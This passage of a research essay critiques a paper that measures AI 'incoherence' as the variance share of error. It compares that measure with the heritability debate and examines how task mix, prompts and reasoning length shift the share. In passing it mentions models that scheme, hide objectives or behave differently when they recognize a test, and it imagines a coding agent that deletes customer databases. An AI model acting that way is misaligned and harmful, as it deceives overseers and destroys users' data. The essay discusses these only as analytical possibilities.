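This damages some of the paper's findings more than others. The results for model size resemble the invented family. For Qwen3 on the hardest MMLU questions and for the toy optimizer, squared bias and variance both fell with size, but variance fell more slowly. So the larger models that the paper describes as more incoherent in these two experiments varied less than the smaller ones. The alternative measures of inconsistency in the October 2026 re-measurement support the same conclusion.

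This objection is weaker against the results for task length. When Hägele and colleagues sorted GPQA questions by how long the frontier models reasoned about them, bias and variance were both higher on questions with longer reasoning, but variance rose more steeply, so it increased in absolute terms as well as relative to bias. In the experiment that compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, the two groups had similar accuracy, so a difference in the amount of error is unlikely to explain the difference in variance share.

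RobertM more or less accepted this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM granted that the paper could have honestly reported a result about task length, and objected to its claims about model size and about superintelligence.

### Whether to ask about the make-up of error

Hägele and colleagues see it as an advantage that the share does not measure the size of the error, because this lets them compare models of very different ability.

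Sohl-Dickstein called the situation in RobertM's example "a much better position to be in", because he expected any unintended goal to vary between copies and over time.

Whether he is right depends on which model we compare the original with. If the other model has a much larger error, the original may be reassuring mainly because its error is small. To isolate the effect of the error's make-up, we should compare the original with a model that has the same total error but the two numbers swapped, so that its squared bias is 0.001 and its variance is 0.000001. With pass/fail tasks, the original model could be one that fails each task once in a thousand runs. The swapped model would be close to one that always fails one particular task in a thousand and always passes the rest.

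Whether unpredictable failures are worse than predictable ones depends on how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. Imagine two coding agents that sometimes delete a customer's database. One does so unpredictably, once in a thousand runs, and the other does so whenever it receives one particular command. A tester could find the command and block it. The unpredictable agent might pass hundreds of tests before it deleted anything, and running it again wouldn't bring the data back. When failures do little harm and are easy to notice, the unpredictable agent is preferable, because a user can retry.

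Sohl-Dickstein's preference therefore needs a further premise, that variation in outcomes reflects variation in goals. That premise is disputed separately, partly over models that scheme and agents that randomize on purpose. If it holds, the make-up of error matters a great deal even when the error is small, because a rare failure by a system with a stable hostile goal could be far worse than a rare blunder. If it doesn't, the share is mostly useful for judging whether retrying will help.

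In the comments, RobertM expected both bias and variance to fall as models became more powerful, but was not confident which would fall faster. Johnston wanted a fuller argument. He thought evidence that alignment was improving faster than capabilities should make a misaligned superintelligence seem less likely, and that a critic should either accept this or explain why the evidence was irrelevant. The size objection provides part of that explanation, because a rising variance share in a model family whose bias and variance are both shrinking shows only that bias is shrinking faster, and bias includes ordinary mistakes as well as wrong goals.

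### A technical term with an everyday meaning

RobertM's other main objection was that some of the paper's conclusions follow only if "incoherence" has its everyday meaning of muddled behaviour that serves no purpose. RobertM called this an implicit motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the modest claim is that variance makes up more of the error, and the bold one is that capable AI systems will be too disorganized to pursue a goal. RobertM pointed out that a superintelligence that completely dominated humanity could easily count as more incoherent than humans under the paper's definition.

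A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* recalled a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*, which warned AI researchers about a similar mistake. A researcher builds something out of mathematics or software, names it after a familiar feature of human minds, experiments on it, and then claims to have discovered something about that feature. To justify the claim, the researcher would have to show that what they built and the feature it is named after are alike in the respects that matter.

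The everyday meaning also creates an apparent conflict with other evidence about AI progress. Another commenter asked how anyone in the industry could believe that more capable agents are becoming less coherent, when companies compete on a benchmark from the research group METR that rewards staying coherent over longer stretches of work. A model can improve on such a benchmark while its variance share rises, because the share measures the make-up of the error and not the amount. The largest model in the invented family fails far less often than the smallest, so it would do better on a test of task completion even with its higher variance share.

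A more sympathetic commenter thought the paper might have a reasonable idea with a confusing name, and proposed two terms instead. "Relative coherence" would describe how well a system's parts work together compared with how well the same parts could work after small rearrangements. "Absolute coherence" would describe the ability to put many things together at all. By the relative standard, Google may be less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do vastly more. The commenter also imagined a young orca civilization, which would be much safer next to a nematode worm than next to a human, even if the worm is more coherent in the relative sense.

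The variance share is relative in much the same way as relative coherence and has the same limitation as a guide to danger, although it compares outcomes with a target rather than looking at a system's parts. RobertM made a related point about Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, saying that if it shows anything interesting, it is that coherence as the raters understood it has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm others.

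### Counting the experiments on model size

Critics also corrected their summaries of the model-size results. RobertM's post originally said coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. Johnston replied that this was false. Sonnet 4, for example, was more coherent than OpenAI's models on some tasks and less coherent on others. RobertM admitted the sentence was sloppy, because it was meant to cover only the experiments on size, not those on reasoning length. The post now says that in most experiments coherence "remained unchanged or increased with size".

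Sohl-Dickstein disputed this version as well. He said the balance was hard to judge and depended on how one weighed the experiments. The paper's summary figure has three panels. He saw a robust link between intelligence and incoherence in two of them, the survey and the toy optimizer, and a mixed link in the third, Qwen3 on MMLU.

This way of counting is hard to defend because it gives a pilot survey with eleven raters the same weight as the measurements on real language models. More importantly, the raters ranked coherence in something like its everyday sense, so their rankings might support the broader "hot mess" theory but aren't evidence about how the variance share changes with size. Without the survey, the figure contains one toy task with a clear trend and one family of language models with a mixed trend. Sohl-Dickstein's count therefore depends on the ambiguity RobertM complained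 about.

### What the revisions changed

The authors accepted some of the criticism. In the comment that suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency", they also promised to revise both the blog post and the paper. Sohl-Dickstein later apologized for having written the blog post much more hastily than the paper, even though people would probably spend more time reading the post. He said the main change was to make clear throughout that the measure concerns the relative contribution of variance.

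RobertM had quoted the original list of implications for AI safety, so we can compare it with the revised one from Hägele and colleagues.

| Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|
| The results "are evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents | The results "are a piece of evidence" for this |
| Variance dominates on complex tasks | Errors are variance dominated on long tasks |
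| Larger models don't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems | Larger models don't reliably reduce error incoherence |
| Incoherent AI isn't safe, because accidents can do serious harm | The method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives |

Changing "complex" to "long" is an improvement, because the experiments measured length. The new point about targets is a substantial concession, since hidden objectives are a large part of what people fear. The third change is less helpful. It drops "on hard problems", the condition under which the result was most informative, since larger Qwen3 models did have lower shares on easy questions. The revision also removes the only point in the list about how much harm inconsistent errors can do.

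The revised post still gives "incoherence" two meanings in close succession. The introduction describes it as unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective, and the next section defines it as variance divided by error.

The authors settled on "error-incoherence" but used it inconsistently. The revised abstract uses the new term in the sentence introducing the model-size results and in the one concluding that scale alone probably won't remove the problem. The sentence between them still says that in several settings larger models "are more incoherent than smaller models". The caption of the opening figure, which RobertM had singled out, still contrasts AI that fails because it is misaligned with AI that fails because it is incoherent.

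The new name fits the survey worst. In the later text, Hägele and colleagues explain that they inverted the raters' coherence rankings to get "error-incoherence", and they report that people judged more intelligent entities to have more of it. The name was meant to restrict the claim to differences between repeated runs, but here it covers opinions about animals, celebrities and companies.

The revised paper keeps its main conclusions, including the forecast of industrial accidents and the call for more research on reward hacking. The new name describes the measure more clearly, but the revision adds no experiment connecting the measure to whether a system has a stable goal.

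## What the heritability dispute established about shares of variance

Heritability has caused much the same trouble as "incoherence". It is a share of variance, its name has a different everyday meaning, and people have used it to argue about what can and can't be changed. Geneticists and philosophers have debated those arguments since the 1970s. The dispute supports a middle view, that a share of variance can correctly describe one population under one set of conditions and answers a few practical questions well.

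### How geneticists define heritability

Take a trait that varies, such as height in a field of plants. Geneticists write its variance as $V_P$, where P stands for phenotype, their word for an observable trait. In the simplest account it has a genetic part and an environmental part:

$$V_P = V_G + V_{\text{env}}.$$

Broad-sense heritability is $V_G/V_P$, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences. Narrow-sense heritability is $V_A/V_P$, where $V_A$ is the additive part of the genetic variance, which comes from genes whose effects add up. For example, a gene's effect is additive if each copy makes a plant taller by the same amount. If one copy makes the plant as tall as two would, some of the genetic variance is not additive. Breeders mostly use the narrow version because parents pass on single copies of genes, not the combinations they carry.

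The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* warns that the two-part sum is rarely accurate. A fuller version adds terms for interaction and covariance. Interaction arises when an environment affects some genotypes (genetic make-ups) more than others, and covariance arises when certain genotypes tend to end up in certain environments. Many estimates depend on the assumption that both terms are small.

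Researchers estimate heritability in humans by comparing twins, because they can't clone people and raise the copies in different homes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary. If both kinds share their upbringing to the same extent, the correlation between identical twins should exceed that between fraternal twins by half the heritability, so researchers double the difference to get their estimate. In the encyclopedia's example, the correlation for height is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.8.

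### Jensen's inference and Lewontin's reply

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen published *How much can we boost IQ and scholastic achievement?* He put the heritability of IQ at about 80 per cent. From this he concluded that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences, because environmental differences could not account for it. Others inferred that there was little point in spending heavily on education for groups with low scores.

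The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied with *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). He thought the main mistake was to treat heritability as a measure of how far an intervention could change a trait. He blamed this partly on confusion between the word's technical and everyday meanings, but also thought the mathematics encouraged it.

Richard Lewontin compared genes and environment to two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks wouldn't show who contributed more. Genes and environment work together in this second way, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

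Geneticists ask how far an individual differs from the average, and how much of that difference is associated with genotype or environment. Lewontin objected that people had substituted this question for the old one "almost without noticing it". The equation used to divide up the difference balances whatever the causes are, because it includes terms for everything left over.

The two parts of the bias–variance decomposition also add up to the total error for any set of outcomes, so the decomposition can't show that there are two separate causes. On a single pass/fail task, we calculate both parts from the same pass rate. A model that passes one run in ten has a variance share of 0.1, but this doesn't mean that randomness caused a tenth of its failures and a wrong aim caused the rest.

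### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a full table of which trait value results from each combination of genotype and environment. Here is an invented one for two genotypes of a plant, with heights in centimetres:

| | Cold | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Genotype 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose half the plants have each genotype. The heritability of height then depends on where they grow:

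| Growing conditions | Total variance | Genetic variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warm | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Half mild, half warm | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0.33 |
| 10% cold, 80% mild, 10% warm | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each genotype's response to temperature is the same in every row. Only the mix of temperatures changes, and heritability goes from 1 to 0. This is what Lewontin meant when he called the analysis local. The 0 in the last row means that the two genotypes have the same average height over that particular mix of temperatures. Genes still have an effect, since the two genotypes react to temperature quite differently.

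We also can't tell from the variance whether a cause is weak or just didn't vary. If every plant grows in the warm, temperature contributes nothing to the variance, but moving a plant of genotype 1 to the cold would cut its height from 30 to 10. In a field containing only genotype 2, temperature again contributes nothing, this time because the plants don't respond to it. Anyone deciding whether to heat a greenhouse needs to know which is true.

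Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. Lewontin showed that Jensen was wrong to describe environmental variance as the amount that would remain if all genetic variation were removed. In the mostly mild field above, the total variance is 10. If we move every plant into the warm, we eliminate all variation in temperature, but the variance rises to 25. If we leave the temperatures alone and sow only genotype 1, we eliminate all genetic variation, but the variance rises to 20.

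The same can happen with a language model. Suppose it always passes a test under two wordings of the prompt and passes half the time under a third. If users choose among the wordings equally often, the pass rate is 5/6 and the variance in results is about 0.14. If everyone uses the third wording, the prompt no longer varies, but the variance in results rises to 0.25.

Lewontin's most important point for policy was that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still be easy to change. Moving the plants from the all-warm field to somewhere mild would make them all the same height. He also cited inborn errors of metabolism, which would be incurable if high heritability meant a trait was fixed. In phenylketonuria, for instance, a genetic fault prevents the body from properly breaking down a component of protein, but a special diet from infancy prevents most of the harm.

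Height is a larger example, and it also counts against Jensen's inference about groups. Its heritability is about 0.8 in many populations. In the mid-nineteenth century, white men born in the United States were about 9 centimetres taller than Dutch men, but by the end of the twentieth century they were about 5 centimetres shorter. The reversal is probably environmental, even though most of the variation *within* each country is genetic.

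A variance share of 0 likewise means that rerunning the model won't fix its errors, but something else might. If an agent always writes dates in the wrong format because its instructions don't specify one, all the error is bias, and adding one sentence to the instructions could remove it. We can't infer from a low share that an error is deep-seated, let alone that it comes from a goal.

Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where every genotype responds to a change of environment by the same amount. Genetic and environmental effects then add, and results from one population carry over to others. He thought this was rare, and as evidence he plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different versions of a chromosome at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at every temperature, but temperature affected most versions differently, and many of the plotted lines crossed, meaning that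 the version with better survival at one temperature did worse at another. He ended by urging geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

### The case for a limited causal reading

The philosopher Neven Sesardic thought Lewontin had greatly overstated his case. In *Making sense of heritability* (2005), he argued that we can usefully measure the separate contributions of heredity and environment to psychological differences between people. He had argued in an earlier paper, *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science*, that philosophers' objections to such work were misconceived and had little to do with the questions scientists were debating.

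Sesardic's best argument is that a local causal claim is still a causal claim. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, explained the disagreement between Sesardic and Lewontin with the example of someone pressing a key to move a cursor. The key press causes the movement, but only because the computer's hardware and software are set up in a certain way. Sesardic took the set-up for granted and asked what difference the key press makes, whereas Lewontin asked what happens when the set-up changes.

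Oftedal agreed that heritability can identify causes in this local sense but was unconvinced by Sesardic's attempts to extend the results. Sesardic expected similar environments to give similar heritabilities. Oftedal replied that for a trait like IQ we don't know which environments count as similar, because apparently small differences between families could have large effects. Sesardic also believed that genetic and environmental effects are often additive. Oftedal found that Sesardic had no direct evidence for this and mainly cited researchers who had found it hard to detect non-additive effects.

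More recent philosophers have also defended limited causal readings of heritability. Egeland argues that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences at least partly cause differences in the trait. *Heritability, causal influence and locality* treats Lewontin's locality problem as at least partly one of stability, meaning that the relation between genotype and trait may not hold when background conditions change. Neither argument justifies Jensen's inference, which was about differences between two populations living in different conditions.

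The parties also disagree about indirect causes. In one of Lewontin's examples, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. The equation would count this simply as heritability of economic success. Sesardic (2002), in *Heritability and Indirect Causation*, answered that objections based on such cases misunderstand the methods of behaviour genetics. But however we define a genetic cause, someone who wants to raise these people's incomes needs to know about the discrimination, and wouldn't learn about it from the heritability.

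The psychologist Eric Turkheimer writes in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that, whatever the heritability of a human behaviour turns out to be, we know essentially nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour.

If we read the variance share in the same limited way, a value above zero shows that what the experimenter varied caused differences in a particular model's outcomes on particular tasks. It doesn't explain how a small random difference early in a run leads to a failed test at the end, and the finding may not hold for another model or another kind of task.

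### The heritability of lifespan

A 2026 dispute over the heritability of human lifespan shows how much a share of variance can change when researchers alter the conditions it describes. Twin studies have typically put this heritability at 20 to 25 per cent, and recent studies of very large family trees at 6 to 16 per cent. In *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%* (*Science*, 2026), Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues argued that these figures were low because so many people in the data had died of causes such as accidents and infections. If one identical twin drowns at 25 and the other lives to 80, the pair lowers the correlation between twins' lifespans despite their shared genes.

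They called such deaths extrinsic, but the old twin records had too little information on causes of death to exclude them. Shenhar and colleagues therefore built models in which a person's risk of dying each year is the sum of a constant extrinsic risk and a risk that rises with age. In their main analysis, genetic differences affect only the risk that rises with age. They fitted the models to historical death rates and twin correlations, simulated new pairs of twins, and gradually lowered the extrinsic risk. For Danish twins born between 1870 and 1900, the measured heritability was 0.23. The combined estimate across their datasets was 0.55 when they set extrinsic risk to zero and included everyone who reached 15.

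The arithmetic is easiest to follow for identical twins. Divide people into groups with the same genes. The correlation between twins is

$$r = \frac{\text{variance between group averages}}{\text{variance between group averages} + \text{variance within groups}}.$$

If the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 3, the correlation is 0.25. Fewer accidents might reduce the variance within groups to 1, which would raise the correlation to 0.5 even if the variance between groups stayed the same. In the researchers' models, extrinsic deaths also push the group averages closer together, so removing those deaths raises the correlation by increasing the variance between groups as well as by reducing the variance within them.

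Real twins show the effect too. Among Swedish twins in the study, extrinsic mortality was about three times as high for those born in 1900–1910 as for those born in 1920–1935. Heritability, uncorrected by the models, roughly doubled over the same period, though Swedish genes are unlikely to have changed much in so few decades.

The blogger dynomight, in *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, objected to the phrase "when confounding factors are addressed", which ends the full title of the *Science* paper. A fatal car crash is part of how long people actually live, whereas a confounding factor distorts an estimate of something else. On dynomight's reading, the researchers had calculated heritability for an imaginary world in which people die only of causes related to ageing. Shenhar and colleagues would partly agree, since they write that heritability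 applies to a particular population, environment and time.

Dynomight thought the model was clever and useful. The twins were born long ago, and fewer people now die young, so the old heritability estimates may be too low for people alive today. But extrinsic mortality hasn't fallen to zero. The paper suggests a modern rate of about one death per thousand people a year, or slightly less, and at that rate its curves give a heritability of 35 to 45 per cent. Dynomight proposed a new title with "about 40%" in it.

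Even the figure for the imaginary world may be too high. *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability* points out that susceptibility to infections or accidents may run in families. A model that leaves this out attributes the resulting resemblance between twins to ageing. In the preprint's simulations, the omission raised the estimated heritability by about 9 percentage points.

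The Weizmann Institute of Science, where several of the researchers work, left out the restriction to intrinsic deaths when it announced that genetics accounts for about 50 per cent of variation in human lifespan. Joris Deelen, who co-wrote the paper, was more careful. He told Atkinson, in *Lifespan may be 50% heritable, study suggests*, that the figure doesn't mean anyone is guaranteed a long life or condemned to a short one.

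Researchers who measure AI errors must also decide what to leave out. Hägele and colleagues, for example, kept the SWE-bench runs that hit the time or message limit. Someone else might discard those runs as extrinsic and calculate the share for the rest. Both shares would be correct, but only the first describes the agent as users would find it under those limits.

### What a share does predict

Geneticists kept using heritability after 1974 because it is useful for some purposes. In *Heritability in the genomics era*, Visscher, Hill and Wray (2008) acknowledge that heritability is continually misunderstood but consider it key to predicting how populations respond to selection and who is at risk of disease. The heritability of a disease, however, depends on the scale geneticists use.

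Its oldest use is the breeder's equation,

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $h^2$ is the narrow-sense heritability, $S$ is how far the chosen parents are above the population average, and $R$ is how far their offspring are above it. Suppose the maize in a field averages 200 centimetres tall and a breeder breeds only from plants that average 220, so $S$ is 20. If $h^2$ is 0.4, the next generation should average 208. The rest of the parents' advantage came from things like good soil, luck and gene combinations that they don't pass on intact.

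The equation works best when somebody controls the breeding. Wild male deer with bigger antlers have more offspring, and antler size is heritable, yet researchers haven't seen average antler size increase over generations. This is probably because well-fed males have both bigger antlers and more offspring, so the males that breed most don't have better genes for antlers.

There is a similar equation for the variance share. Suppose we run a model $E$ times on a task, with each run independent of the others, and use the average of the outcomes. Averaging leaves the squared bias unchanged and divides the variance by $E$. If the variance share is $s$, squared bias is a fraction $1-s$ of the original error and variance is a fraction $s$, so

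$$\text{new error} = \text{error} \times \left(1 - s + \frac{s}{E}\right).$$

A model with an error of 0.20 and a variance share of 0.75 has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15. Averaging two runs would reduce the error to 0.125. Averaging ten would reduce the variance to 0.015 and the error to 0.065, but no number of runs could bring the error below 0.05. If the model had the same error but a variance share of 0.25, averaging ten runs would reduce the error only to 0.155.

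Averaging therefore removes a proportion $s(1-1/E)$ of the error. We multiply the variance share by the strength of the intervention to get the size of the response, just as we do with $h^2$ in the breeder's equation. The share is useful for this calculation, which requires no assumptions about the model's goals.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance share followed this pattern, falling as the groups grew. Averaging independent runs had to give this result, so the experiment confirms that the method works but reveals little about o4-mini. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have similar effects. That claim is more interesting because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

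The formula can mislead if the repeated runs hold fixed something that varied in the original measurement of the share. On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random sampling. Suppose a third of the variance of 0.15 in our example came from the prompt. Running one prompt ten times would reduce only the other two thirds. The expected error would then be 0.11 instead of 0.065, with 0.05 from squared bias, 0.05 from the prompt and 0.01 from sampling.

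It must also be possible to average the outcomes, which works for probabilities but not for computer programs. A majority vote is a different procedure, and it can increase the error rate. If a model chooses the right option 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong option otherwise, a single run is wrong 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three runs is wrong about 65 per cent of the time. With enough runs, the majority is almost always wrong.

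### Where the comparison breaks down

Genetic and environmental variance both measure differences between individuals and don't depend on a target, but squared bias does. The four runs that gave 12, 14, 12 and 14 had a variance share of 0.1 because the target was 10. If the target had been 13, the same outputs would have had a squared bias of 0 and a variance share of 1. The variance share therefore depends on a judgement about what the model should have done, as well as on the local conditions that worried Lewontin.

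Researchers can, however, estimate the variance share of AI error much more reliably than heritability. Twin studies assume that interaction and covariance are small, which critics can always question. When AI error is measured as squared distance, squared bias and variance add up to it exactly. A computer also draws the random numbers for each run without regard to the task, whereas people's genes can influence the environments they live in. Lewontin's objections to how people interpret a share still apply.

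Experimenters can also copy a model exactly and run it as often as they like. A twin study observes the same genotype at most twice, while Hägele and colleagues collected hundreds of answers to each question from one model. Lewontin said that norms of reaction for complex human traits were impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a variety of environments. Researchers can measure much of an AI model's norm of reaction by giving an agent the same job with different instructions, tools and chances to misbehave, and recording what it does. They can't cover every situation, and an agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test, but they can observe how its behaviour changes with its circumstances instead of inferring this from a share of variance.

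## How far the share depends on which tasks and prompts are sampled

The variance share, like heritability, depends on the conditions in which it is measured. Testing the same model on a different mix of tasks can change the share a great deal.

Suppose a coding agent always fails to migrate databases but fixes each display bug in half its runs. With pass/fail scoring, each migration adds 1 to the total error and nothing to the total variance, because the agent fails it in every run. Each display bug adds 0.5 to the error and 0.25 to the variance.

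| Task set | Total variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 migrations, 10 display bugs | 2.5 | 15 | 0.17 |
| 10 migrations, 90 display bugs | 22.5 | 55 | 0.41 |

The agent is the same in both rows, and only the test differs. A company that ran the first test and later the second might wrongly report that its agent had become far less coherent.

The task mix can also change which of two agents looks less consistent. Suppose a second agent completes a fifth of its migrations and fixes every display bug. All its failures are on migrations, so its share is 0.2 whatever the mix. The first agent's share is slightly lower than that on the first task set and about twice as high on the second.

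Real benchmarks differ at least as much. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents operate a computer, includes five runs of each of 50 tasks. The agent passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Of the 32 failed runs, 30 were on tasks it never solved, so the variance share is only about 0.06. With an alternative set-up called Fast I/O, the pass rate was almost the same (86.8 per cent instead of 87.2), but the share is about 0.15 because more of the failures were on tasks that the agent sometimes passed. Only a few tasks account for the difference, so it could be chance.

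*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows a very different pattern. In five runs of the model GLM-5.1, 15 of the 32 test cases passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 changed between runs. The share is between 0.23 and 0.76, depending on how often those 16 failed. The testers chose GLM-5.1 because it could finish many of the cases but its results varied. A much stronger model might have passed nearly all the cases every time, and a much weaker one might have failed nearly all of them.

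The overall score did not show this variation. *AgentLens* combines several measures into a quality index out of 100, and the index's standard deviation over the five runs was only 0.94, even though half the cases had changed. A steady benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of a low variance share. Scores are also steadier on some benchmarks than on others. When *AgentSWE* (2026) re-evaluated unchanged agents on five benchmarks, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 4.5 to 20.8.

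### What counts as randomness

The share also depends on what the tester varies between runs of the same task. For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of worked examples and took three samples with each. If a model's answer to a question never changed for a given prompt, but was right after one set of examples and wrong after another, they would have counted the difference as variance. On the safety questions, they resampled without changing the prompt, so they would have counted a consistent mistake caused by its wording as bias.

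The law of total variance separates the two sources. Write $f$ for the outcome of a run and $P$ for the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid P)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid P]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

The first term is how much outcomes vary when we repeat one prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is how much the average outcome differs from prompt to prompt.

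Suppose a model passes a task 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 10 per cent of the time with another, and we use the two equally often. The variance within each wording is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The two pass rates each lie 0.4 from their average of 0.5, so the variance between wordings is 0.16. We can treat the wording as part of the randomness, or treat each wording as a separate task:

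| What varies between runs of a task | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and sampling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sampling only | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Both rows describe exactly the same runs. Reclassifying the wording moves 0.16 from variance to squared bias.

Temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours the most likely next word, mainly affects within-prompt variance. In theory, a temperature of zero removes this variance because the model always picks the most likely word, but between-prompt variance may grow. If our model at temperature zero always passed with the first wording and always failed with the second, the within-prompt variance would fall to 0, the between-prompt variance would rise to 0.25, and the total would stay the same.

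Using only one prompt removes the between-prompt part of the variance, but the share then depends on which prompt we chose. It is 0.9 with the first wording and 0.1 with the second.

The GPQA and MMLU data are enough to estimate both the within-prompt and the between-prompt variance. The spread among three samples with the same worked examples gives the within-prompt variance. To get the between-prompt variance, we take the variance of the ten averages and subtract a third of the within-prompt variance, which accounts for chance differences between averages of three samples. The published share combines the two.

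In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the between-prompt part can be large. They altered benchmark questions without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. The most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points over six benchmarks, and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. They then divided the variation in right and wrong answers into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to different versions of the same question. The second part was about half for most of the freely downloadable models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it was over half.

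These figures are upper limits. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so their measure of prompt sensitivity includes any randomness from sampling. They also divided by the total variance in pass/fail results, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average pass rate, whereas the variance share divides by the error, $1-\bar p$. For a single model and benchmark, multiplying their fraction by $\bar p$ converts it into a variance share. A model with 80 per cent accuracy and a fraction of 0.5 would have a variance share of 0.4 if we counted each altered prompt as a run.

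The balance between prompts and sampling also depends on what we measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples per prompt. Prompts explained 36.4 per cent of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 10.6 per cent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4.2 per cent and sampling 33.7 per cent. In both cases, differences between models explained most of the remaining variance.

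Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove run-to-run variation in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the same 500 SWE-bench issues that Hägele and colleagues used. Over ten repetitions of the whole benchmark, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one agent built on Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent, because rounding, the way a server groups requests and similar details can change the model's output. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and went on to try different solutions.

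The scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, also affects how large the share can be. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the issues with one scaffold and 34.9 per cent with another, which lowers the maximum pass/fail variance share from about 0.64 to 0.35.

### Length and difficulty

The choice of tasks complicates the paper's most robust finding, that the share rises with the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by reasoning length, so each group contained different questions, with harder ones in the groups with longer reasoning. These differences between the questions might have raised the share even if longer reasoning itself had no effect.

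The second experiment avoids this problem by splitting each question's runs into a longer and a shorter half. But on GPQA, runs of the same question also differed in their worked examples, and some examples might both lengthen the reasoning and lead to unusual answers.

Some evidence also suggests that long runs are a symptom of difficulty. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly on maths problems. In the raw samples, longer solutions tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25 for one small Qwen3 model. When they paired short and long solutions that followed the same plan for the same problem, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared for most of the reasoning models. They didn't measure the variance share, but their result shows that comparing runs of the same question doesn't isolate the effect of length.

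The size of any within-question effect also depends on the questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model solved some of the time. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and stayed low on the hardest. With pass/fail scoring, a question that a model always or never solves has no variance in either half, so a set with few questions it solves only sometimes would show little effect.

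A later critique on LessWrong explained the within-question result differently. On many questions, short plausible arguments might support only one or two of the answer options, while longer ones could support more. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of how the question was written, regardless of the model.

For example, suppose the correct answer is A. Short runs choose A 60 per cent of the time and B the rest of the time. Long runs also choose A 60 per cent of the time but divide their mistakes equally among B, C and D. If we score answers by squared distance, the variance share is 0.60 for the short runs and 0.73 for the long ones, although both are equally accurate.

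This is only a possibility, because the critic had no data on how many options short and long arguments can support, but it is a reasonable one and the experiment can't rule it out. Something similar could happen on SWE-bench, where a long run might end in any of several faulty patches that break different tests.

The finding is still useful as a description. On these task sets, when a model reasoned for longer than usual on a question, its errors were less likely to repeat. Someone deciding when to run a second attempt could treat a long first attempt as a sign that the second may come out differently, whatever the cause. But we can't conclude that making a model reason for longer would make its errors less consistent.

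To find that out, an experimenter has to control the length of the reasoning. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small reasoning models. Whenever a model tried to finish reasoning, they removed the marker that ended it and inserted "Wait". In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000. For the smallest model, they also measured the entropy of the answers, or how spread out they were, and found that it rose with the extra reasoning.

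This suggests that forced reasoning can make answers less consistent, but we can't infer how the variance share changed, because the total error changed too. A model forced to continue after it was ready to answer may also behave differently from one that needed the extra time. The larger reasoning budgets that Hägele and colleagues assigned mostly had the opposite effect, but a model can still use more or less of its budget on a particular run.

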